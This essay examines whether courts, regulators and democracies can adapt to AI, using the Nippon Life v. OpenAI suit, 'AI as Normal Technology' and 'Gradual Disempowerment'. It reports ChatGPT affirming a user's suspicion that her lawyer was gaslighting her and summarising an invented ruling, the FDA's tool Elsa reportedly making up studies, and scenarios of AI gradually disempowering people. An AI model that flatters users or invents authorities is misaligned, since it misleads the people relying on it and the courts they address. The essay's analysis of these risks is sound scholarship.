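# Advanced AI and the institutions expected to adapt to it

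## The adaptation argument and the objection to it

Adaptation optimism is the view that society's institutions, such as courts, legislatures, regulators, the press and markets, will adjust to artificial intelligence (AI) in time, as they adjusted to electricity and the car. People who hold this view do not usually deny that AI will do harm, but they expect these institutions to find the harm and control it, because they did so with earlier machines. The main objection is that AI also changes the institutions that have to adjust. It does part of their work, alters the information they receive and changes who has power over them.

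A lawsuit in Chicago shows both sides of the problem. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in the federal court for northern Illinois. Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against it in January 2024 and gave up the right to sue again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her that she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and carried on alone, using ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, then 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements.

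The judge refused to reopen the case. Nippon Life says that in a second lawsuit Dela Torre filed 44 motions, memoranda and other requests, along with 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One of these relied on a 2013 federal ruling, cited as *Carr v. Gateway*. According to the insurer, no case has that title and citation, and a search for the citation turns up a dispute about unpaid overtime. The complaint reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT summarises the supposed 2013 ruling.

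The court that received all this must now decide whether OpenAI practised law without a licence. Kalish explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) that the statute at issue dates from the mid-1800s and that its drafters had unlicensed individuals in mind. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit, arguing that responsibility lies with the people who misuse its chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending in October. The court therefore has to decide how the law treats AI legal advice while it handles many AI-drafted filings, including some that cite invented law.

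### Institutions and how they adapt

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms that organises a field of life, such as law or journalism. An organisation is a particular body that works within an institution, such as a court or a newspaper. The economist Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), calls institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players. His "rules" cover written law, unwritten norms and how people enforce both.

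The distinction between institutions and organisations matters because only organisations, and the people in them, can act. "The law responded to the car" is shorthand for legislatures passing statutes, judges changing doctrine, police forces taking on new duties and drivers learning new habits. Institutions and organisations can also fail separately. Journalism can carry on after a newspaper closes, while a country's court system would be in trouble if litigants stopped trusting its rulings, even if every court stayed open and fully staffed.

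Adaptation means changes in rules, practices or organisations that reduce a technology's harms or secure its benefits. It requires noticing a harm, agreeing on its cause, making a rule, enforcing the rule and revising it. The courts have had to attempt all five steps.

False citations are hard to notice because they look like real ones until somebody looks them up. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo, Texas, has one of the busiest dockets in the United States, wrote that there are "scant resources to spare" for the task, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

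The parties in Chicago disagree about the cause. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the alleged wrongs require. According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, and that a company is responsible for its products. The remedy depends on who is right, because courts can fine users who are at fault, but if the fault lies in the product, someone has to change it.

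One person who controls a rule can change it quickly. Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, saw a lawyer type prompts into his phone and consult the replies while she questioned him. She then revised her courtroom guidelines to forbid this, according to EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026). Making rules for the whole judiciary has gone less well. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials moving closer to shelving the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers, slow policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

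In one example of enforcement, a Florida appeal court in November 2026 prohibited a disbarred lawyer from submitting his own filings in his case. The order applies only to him and that case. He had allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated, as Hill reported in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (2026).

Revision takes longest, and the licensing law in the Chicago suit is itself an example. Illinois judges were already applying the statute against unlicensed individuals in 1841. Corporations began to do legal work later in the century, and in 1917 the state passed a second statute to stop them. That counts as successful adaptation, but it took decades. (Nippon Life, oddly, did not invoke the 1917 statute, which Kalish considers the more obvious fit.)

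North calls institutions that do this well over long periods "adaptively efficient". Nobody knows the right solution in advance, so such institutions let people try many solutions and get rid of the ones that fail. On this account, the first rule does not have to be good, but the process of correction has to survive. Errors must come to light, and somebody must have the power and a motive to fix them.

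### The argument and its unstated premise

Adaptation optimists seldom set their reasoning out step by step, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Earlier technologies, such as electricity and the car, did serious harm as they spread.
2. Institutions responded, and their responses brought the harm down to a level that society could live with.
3. AI is similar to those technologies in the respects that matter.
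4. Therefore institutions will respond to AI as well, and will bring its harms down to a tolerable level.

This is an argument from analogy, so nearly everything depends on what "the respects that matter" are. AI could resemble electricity in how slowly it spreads, or in how much factories and offices must reorganise to profit from it, and the conclusion still would not follow. The step from past success to future success needs something more specific:

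- *Unstated premise:* the technology leaves the institutions that must respond to it able to respond.

This seems obvious for most machines. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of the argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. The trading programs had disrupted a market but had not taken over the regulators' work or removed investors' reasons for wanting a remedy, so the people who had to respond could still do so.

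The premise is a matter of degree. An institution can change and still adapt, as long as it keeps enough ability to get through the five steps. The premise is uncertain even for older technologies, since some of them changed the press and politics a good deal. How much they did so, and whether adaptation succeeded anyway, are historical questions. The answers affect how much AI would have to differ from those technologies for the analogy to fail.

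### Three channels

Reflexivity here means a technology's effect on the institutions that have to respond to it. The objection to adaptation optimism is that AI's reflexivity is large enough to put the unstated premise in doubt. AI can affect these institutions through three channels.

AI can automate an institution's work. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, uses AI to vet court documents as she faces a growing number of filings from people without lawyers. That may be a sensible way to keep up. But if courts generally left most of the reading to software, they could gradually lose the people able to recognize when it was wrong. Judges and clerks learn to tell sound legal reasoning from an imitation of it by reading a great deal of both.

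AI can also affect the information an institution relies on. Dela Torre's citation of *Carr v. Gateway* is a clear example. Common-law courts decide disputes by looking to earlier decisions, so citing a ruling that no court made misinforms them about the law. A large volume of filings can also do harm, even when every page is accurate. The share of US federal civil suits brought by people without lawyers rose from about 11 percent to 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, but judges have no more attention to give. Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, has warned litigants that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings, as Mach reports in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (2026).

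The remaining channel is leverage, the ability of a group to make an institution take account of its interests. A union that can stop production by striking has leverage over employers, and usually over legislators as well. If employers can replace its members with AI, the union loses that leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to states, which would have less reason to represent citizens if they no longer needed to tax their labour. Unlike the other channels, this one can fail without anything going wrong inside the institution. A legislature could notice a harm, understand its cause and still do nothing, because the people suffering it could no longer press for a rule. This fits North's account, in which the bargaining power of the interested parties decides where rules change.

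None of the channels leads only to harm. Software that can invent a citation can also help check one, and courts in northern New York and Alaska have introduced chatbots to guide people without lawyers, as Pierga notes in *GPT, Esquire* (2026). A critic therefore has to show that the changes AI makes to institutions, taken together, leave them less able to adapt.

### How much the objection claims

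Critics can press the objection with more or less force, and it is easy to slide from one version to another without noticing.

The strong version of the objection is that AI damages institutions so much that their record of adapting to electricity and cars gives no reason to expect them to adapt again. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". But even if the analogy fails, predicting collapse requires a separate argument, because institutions might cope with AI by some means that nobody needed for the car.

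The moderate version of the objection is that the analogy holds only under certain conditions. Courts, for example, might adapt well as long as someone independent of the software checks the citations and people harmed by AI can still get a hearing, but badly once either condition lapses. An optimist who cites the history of the car would then also have to name the conditions and show that the institution under discussion meets them.

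On the weak version, the analogy still holds, and the process is merely slower and more expensive than before. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown University, takes a similar view in an interview with Pierga. He sees the task as making existing safeguards, such as citation checks, work on a larger scale. Dela Torre's first case fits the weak version rather well. The judge denied her motion to reopen about three weeks after she filed it, explaining clearly that second thoughts about a settlement are no ground for undoing it. The court reached its decision in the ordinary way, but AI added some thirty other filings for the court and the insurer to deal with. One such case cannot show what would happen if most cases were like it.

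All three versions differ from the common complaint that AI is moving too fast. Someone who makes that complaint can believe that institutions are sound and will catch up if given more time, or if the technology slows down. If the problem is reflexivity, more time might not help, because a technology that spread over fifty years could still erode the skills, information or leverage that a response depends on. This is why Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on gradual progress, although they also warn separately that AI may outpace regulators.

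The difference affects which replies work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations and institutions can change only so fast. If they are right, this is a good answer to the complaint about speed but only a partial answer to the objection from reflexivity. A court can slow the automation of judging by putting off its own use of AI. It has far less control over whether litigants use AI, and their filings arrive whether or not the court has adopted it. The two problems can also make each other worse, since an institution that AI has weakened will fall behind at a pace of change it could once have managed.

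Adaptation optimists expect institutions to adjust to AI much as they adjusted to earlier technologies. Their critics hold that AI undermines institutions' ability to adjust, so past success is a poor guide. A third group thinks AI can strengthen that ability, for example by helping people without lawyers make arguments that a court can follow and by helping the court check them.

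## The case that institutions will adapt as they did before

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed form of adaptation optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They have since extended it in several pieces. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is a new species whose abilities will transform society whatever people do.

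They hold that institutions can adapt as they did before, but they do not promise that institutions will. They claim that AI's effects will arrive over decades, giving institutions time to adapt and people many chances to shape those effects. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), calls this view as much a prescription as a prediction.

### From invention to diffusion

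The argument starts with a distinction between four things that people often group together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, which may require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building the next language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

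Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. Invention slows when computing power is scarce or expensive, and when researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the later stages would still hold back their effects. For this reason, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

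Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for improving the software. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, that loop took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could scale up each round of driving.

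Unreliability is one obstacle to using AI agents at work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan describes testing models released over roughly two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, so a firm could give it those tasks. But it might instead fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, and then it would need constant supervision.

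Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. Almost a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to the guide.

Diffusion is the slowest stage, since it often requires many organisations to change together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. In medicine, there are good reasons for caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the illness from the treatment. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues compiled about 50 uses of machine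 learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

### Why factories took forty years

The main historical example for this view is the electrification of factories, taken from *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Before electricity, a factory had one massive steam engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam plant with an electric generator and left the rest of the factory unchanged. This was not profitable, which is partly why they were slow to electrify.

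Electricity could deliver power wherever a machine stood, so factory owners could arrange machines in the order the work required instead of wherever the belts could reach. To take advantage of this, they had to redesign the building around the production line, then change how they organised the work and controlled the process. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so firms had to hire and train them differently. Narayanan's keynote adds new labour laws to the list. Nobody could have planned all this in advance, and firms in many industries worked it out by experiment. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics.

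Narayanan expects AI to follow the same course. He thinks firms will gain little from adding it to existing jobs and more once they have reorganised the work, which could take a couple of decades. In July 2026 he said this reorganisation had not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

The electrification of factories is good evidence that benefits come slowly, but weaker evidence about harms, because an electrified factory could injure a worker on its first day, decades before it made anyone richer. Factory owners also had an easier task than courts and legislatures have with AI, because they had chosen to buy the machines and would profit from adapting successfully. Nor did electrification make the owners worse at redesigning their factories, whereas AI might weaken the institutions that have to adapt to it.

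### How slow diffusion buys time

If AI spreads slowly, the argument goes, institutions benefit because both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it. Everyone between the laboratory and the public, including product designers, employers, professional bodies and regulators, can therefore influence the results. Organisations also tend to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They would not let a robot run a company if it had broken traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly.

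*AI as Normal Technology* argues that when companies compete by neglecting safety, as they did in American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants, among other industries, the race ends once regulation makes them bear the cost. The paper sees a recent parallel in self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four large developers, became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and General Motors eventually gave up on it. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

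The case depends mostly on the authors' claim, though, that institutions set the pace at which AI spreads. If AI can spread through medicine only as hospitals and regulators reorganize to use it, it cannot spread faster than they adapt.

This works when the institution that has to adapt also controls adoption. A hospital can decline to buy a sepsis tool, and the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a medical device. Courts do not control whether litigants like Dela Torre use AI.

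Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as an exception. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Social harms are much harder to trace to the algorithm that selects what people see, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Regulators were slow to act, while competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendations in their feeds. Even with cars, nobody expected manufacturers to be responsible for safety in the early decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A misleading news summary or a mass of plausible legal filings seems closer to social media, so the precedent for successful adaptation may be weakest in the areas that institutions rely on for information.

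They also reject technological determinism, the view that a technology's nature determines its effects on society. They point out that even good forecasters of AI's abilities do badly on its social effects. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would look like in 2026, and the guide calls his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says his social ones were mostly in the wrong direction. If the effects depend on what people choose, neither decay nor adaptation is inevitable for institutions. A critic can accept this and still worry that AI will leave people with less information to base their choices on, or less power to put their choices into effect.

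### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay relied on figures from August 2024, when 40 percent of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The same survey found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20 percent of adults in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor gave this comparison little weight because a PC was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs almost nothing.

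Newer figures still fit their account of firms, because they show an economy far from reorganised four years after ChatGPT appeared. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent used it daily.

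The figures for individual users look different. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had played down ChatGPT's rapid early growth, noting that it apparently went only from 100 million to 200 million users over the following year, once the curious had tried it. That slowdown proved a poor guide to later growth. They could fairly reply that a weekly user may only ask for a recipe, and that neither OpenAI's count nor the two surveys show how much people have changed the way they work.

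Even light use of AI, though, can be enough to affect institutions. Harms that depend on firms reorganising will probably arrive slowly, but one person with a chatbot can cause harm as soon as they have access. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) accepts this for deliberate attackers, who can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A litigant can also cause harm this way without intending to.

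In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also change their minds about why AI seems to be arriving unusually fast. They had attributed this feeling to a cognitive bias, but decided that explanation was mostly wrong. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had often waited years for prices to fall, and had practised at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, without that buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor think this speeds up diffusion only slightly. But a school or a court also loses the years in which it could have watched a few early users before dealing with the rest.

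### The resilience policy

Since the authors doubt that anyone can foresee AI's effects, they want societies to become better at dealing with surprises. They call this resilience, borrowing a definition from Marchant and Stevens: a system's capacity to deal with harm while keeping its core functions. They prefer it to precaution, which requires knowing the risks in advance, and to relying on lawsuits, where it may be hard to prove what caused the damage. *AI as Normal Technology* groups the measures under four headings:

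- *Protecting the foundations of democracy*, including a free press and equitable labour markets.
- *Building knowledge and competence*, through research funding, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers and wider public understanding of AI.
- *Preparing specific defences*, such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves.
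- *Spreading AI and its oversight more widely*, by encouraging competition and open models, and by having several regulators instead of one.

The authors think everything except the last group would help however AI turns out. They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still prefer it to nonproliferation (limits on who may have powerful AI) because one cheap training method or leaked model could defeat such limits.

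Most of these measures need a working government, because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Asked why more hasn't been done, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that "we are not great at normal policymaking". They describe a US government hampered by veto points and procedures that have built up over decades. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate supported, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. AI did not cause these problems, but they left one of the institutions expected to adapt to it in poor shape before it arrived.

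Their emphasis has shifted accordingly. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They still hold that human and organisational change sets the pace. They also say that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Adapting to advanced AI, they say, will take "dramatic institutional change", which is quite different from expecting institutions to manage much as they did before.

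### Do the authors already accept the objection?

*AI as Normal Technology* assumes by default that AI, despite obvious differences, is similar enough to past technologies that established patterns should hold unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a reasonable starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on the critic. But its example of such a pattern is diffusion theory, which describes how technologies spread, not whether institutions will be able to respond.

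"AI as Normal Technology" also contains some evidence against the view that institutions will adapt. It calls for protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those "weakened by AI, such as the free press and ...". It says that AI has harmed journalism, and that many of the deals between publishers and AI companies are exploitative because publishers cannot bargain collectively. It also argues that if AI is a normal technology, the decline of the press, the concentration of power and democratic backsliding are far more important risks than an AI catastrophe.

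These admissions imply that AI could weaken part of society's response to it. Reporters help discover what a technology is doing, and workers with bargaining power give politicians a reason to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat damage to both as another problem to repair, and say that AI is amplifying instabilities that already existed. They do not consider how much the damage reduces the chance of repair. They might answer that the Industrial Revolution also brought exploitation and inequality, and that socialism arose in response. That precedent is fair as long as the people AI harms can still organise and be heard.

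*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies the same framework to the legal system, and its conclusion is not especially optimistic. Winning a lawsuit depends less on how good your lawyers are than on whether they are better than the other side's. If AI makes both sides more productive, each produces more, and winning may cost as much as before. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan think something like this happened with discovery, the stage at which parties exchange documents, though they acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but in their account lawyers used the growing mass of digital documents to run up their opponents' costs.

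Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. They expect judges to respond by taking longer over cases or delegating more of them. There is a precedent in US debt collection suits, which rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some state courts responded with "judgeless courtrooms" and lax standards of evidence. Curl and colleagues think AI might change how courts decide cases before the courts have settled how to respond to it. They want judges to adopt AI by deliberate choice, not because a flood of AI-assisted filings forces them to.

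The proposed remedy is reform, which has a mixed record so far. Utah and Arizona both relaxed their rules on who may own a law firm or offer legal services. There was little evidence of harm to consumers, and Utah's regulator received only twenty complaints in total, but lawyers and commerce groups asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the schemes. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised providers rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona but fell from 39 to 11 in Utah, where the court tightened the requirements.

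The authors accept the weak version of the objection, that adapting will be harder than before, and in law they come close to accepting the moderate one. In their account, good outcomes depend on reforms that courts and legislatures may or may not make. They do not accept the strong version, and their evidence does not establish it.

### Whether electricity is the right comparison

Other critics think Kapoor and Narayanan have put AI in the wrong class of technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this issue in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agrees with them about jobs, since growth was average and US unemployment was below 5 percent. He disagrees with them about safety. AI develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, and he thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies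 from selling certain products.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such measures have a bad history. The US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They add that for years software has been better than people at finding certain security flaws, and that this helped defenders because they could use it too. They concede that 15-year-olds took down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. This is a decent argument about what governments should do, but it does less to show that AI is comparable to electricity.

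The pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) raises a more basic challenge in *AI is not a normal technology*, and thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything a human can, only better, including managing other AIs. If so, the factory analogy breaks down, because the redesigned factory still needed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into specifying and supervising what AI does, but those jobs would not be there if AI did the supervising better.

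In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argues that no laboratory breakthrough could put everyone out of work, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medicine can need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, however clever its designer. He says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doubts that even this would remove the outside obstacles, though according to the guide, the thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens.

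Some of those obstacles are facts of nature, such as the time a disease takes to respond to treatment. Others are rules, which people can change. Narayanan says that a world in which AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the systems behaved well, and that preventing it will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. His answer to the hardest case therefore depends on legislatures and regulators still being able and willing to refuse to allow it, and the objection from reflexivity is that they may not be.

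## The case that AI undermines the institutions that must adapt

Critics give three reasons to doubt that legislatures and regulators will remain able to keep AI within limits. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions lose the ability to change when they use AI in their own work. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could end that need. The economist Samuel Hammond expects people outside institutions to use cheap AI to overwhelm them.

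### Decay from within

Hartzog and Silbey revised *How AI Destroys Institutions* in June 2026, and the new abstract on the research site SSRN shows that they kept the bleak conclusion in its title. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarizes their view as being that AI does this damage mostly while working exactly as intended, rather than through misuse. They have in mind chatbots, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision-making software.

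Hartzog and Silbey think that institutions change from within. The March of Dimes, an American charity that set out to cure polio, turned to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality after the polio vaccine succeeded. In their view, a change like this takes people who know the work, clear responsibilities, and enough trust for colleagues to argue about the rules and then keep to them. Hartzog and Silbey say AI erodes all of these because of its "affordances", the uses that a thing's design encourages. They argue that AI systems are designed in a way that encourages people to let them do the thinking, much as the shape of a mug encourages people to lift it to their mouths.

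Expertise suffers whether or not the AI is right. If it is right, the staff who would have worked out the answer get less practice. The organisation also loses the chance for one employee to teach the next, who then adapts the lesson to new circumstances. If the AI is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the mistake, which takes the skill that staff are losing. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. This is suggestive, but self-reported effort cannot show that an institution loses its expertise over a generation.

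One of their examples bears on the idea that institutions control how fast AI spreads. The US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a medical device, but it has handed parts of its approval process to an AI system called Elsa, which its employees say makes up studies. A regulator that relied on such a tool could keep the power to refuse approval while getting worse at judging when to use it.

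AI also removes chances for people to object. When an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the treatment now costs more, not which rule produced the decision. People can't contest a rule they can't see, and contesting rules is one of the main ways bad ones come to light. Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions sometimes need a person who will disobey. In 1983 a computer falsely warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov of incoming American missiles, and he chose not to pass the warning up the chain of command. In their view, an AI system can't show that kind of courage because it has no job or standing among colleagues to lose.

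The last part of the argument is that AI isolates people. A chatbot that flatters its users gives them less practice at disagreeing with others, and AI can also damage relations between coworkers. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 study in which Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues examined "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of recipients saw the coworker who sent it as less capable and less reliable than before, and 42 percent saw them as less trustworthy.

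Part of the case comes from the best-known optimists about adaptation, Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that predictive AI makes good predictions only if nothing else changes. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that an institution run on such predictions would keep repeating its past. They make a similar point about generative AI, which they think rarely produces a truly original idea. That claim is already out of date, since AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Their point about courage still holds, because a system can be inventive yet have no reason to defy its superiors.

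A more serious weakness is that the argument is inconsistent about whether the harm comes from AI's design or from people's temptation to take shortcuts. Hartzog and Silbey call the effects inevitable, even in the best deployments. But they also say that AI might live up to its makers' hopes if people were less drawn to shortcuts, and they blame financial pressure for the replacement of staff. If temptation and money cause the harm, then rules and budgets could limit it, and the argument supports only the moderate version of the objection. A footnote in their paper also suggests that institutions can resist such pressure. When companies such as Lexis offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that the schools train students to use them, universities built free public databases.

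The remedies they propose include outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, as well as electoral reform and more local action. But a legislature would have to pass the bans, so the plan can work only if at least one institution has escaped the decay they describe.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. In his abstract, which *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces next to the original paper's, he suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with universities, courts and newspapers as they should work. Real ones often fall short, and AI might repair some of their failings as well as add to them.

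Access to justice is his clearest case. Poor legal help from a chatbot looks bad next to a competent lawyer's, but many people would otherwise get no help at all. Dela Torre's dispute with Nippon Life doesn't fit this argument well. She already had a lawyer, who had advised her correctly, so a competent lawyer was the right comparison for her, though it probably isn't for a tenant who faces eviction alone.

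Perlman is right that a claim about destruction needs a baseline. But his comparison mainly measures whether AI makes an institution better or worse at its work now, and adaptation depends on whether the institution will be able to notice and fix its mistakes later. A legal aid office that used AI to help twice as many clients and stopped hiring trainees would have improved by Perlman's measure, but in ten years it might have nobody who could tell when the software was wrong.

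Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, also thinks the question of baselines somewhat beside the point. On his reading, Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey regard the possible loss as so catastrophic and irreversible that it calls for precaution. (He also passes on Perlman's disclosure that Anthropic's model Claude was "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text".)

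Horwitz has a different doubt, about cause. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of its opinion pages, a separate part of the paper, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had stopped respecting institutional roles before chatbots arrived. He suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that was already underway. If so, some of the decay would continue without AI, and evidence that an institution is failing is not enough to show that AI is responsible.

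Hartzog and Silbey came closest to a rejoinder in a March 2026 interview, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). The three discussed the gap between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, and the case for building AI tools for a particular institution instead of deploying general-purpose ones. Anyone who accepts that case has moved some way from the view that AI harms institutions even at its best. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admired the paper but urged a similar narrowing. He wanted "Generative" in the title because he thinks the critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI.

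### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a risk that could arise even in an institution that works very well.

1. States, economies and cultures give people a fair amount of what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People secure this partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
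3. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work and thought, and those who refuse to use it lose out to those who do.
4. As the need for people shrinks, so does their influence, and the systems drift away from what people want.
5. Drift in one system makes the others worse, until people can no longer reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues put most weight on the influence that people exert without trying, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending. Firms therefore have to attend to people both as workers and as customers. If AI did the work, firms would no longer need most people as workers, and those people would lose the income that makes them matter as customers. This could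 happen without any AI system scheming to seize power.

Governments need people too. Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed taxes, skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Past tyrannies could do terrible things, but they collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state that no longer depended on people for tax revenue, policing and administration would not face that limit.

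The argument that a government's dependence on its citizens matters draws on evidence from rentier states, which live mainly on outside income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on what their citizens earn. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to get involved in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. The argument is that a government funded by taxes on AI companies could become similarly indifferent to everyone else.

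The comparison with oil states is useful but imperfect. Oil states still need soldiers, police officers and clerks, so AI could reduce a government's dependence on people more than oil did. But many oil states had no strong legislature when the money arrived, whereas a long-established democracy would already have elections, parties and courts when AI arrived. The extent to which oil damages democracy is also disputed.

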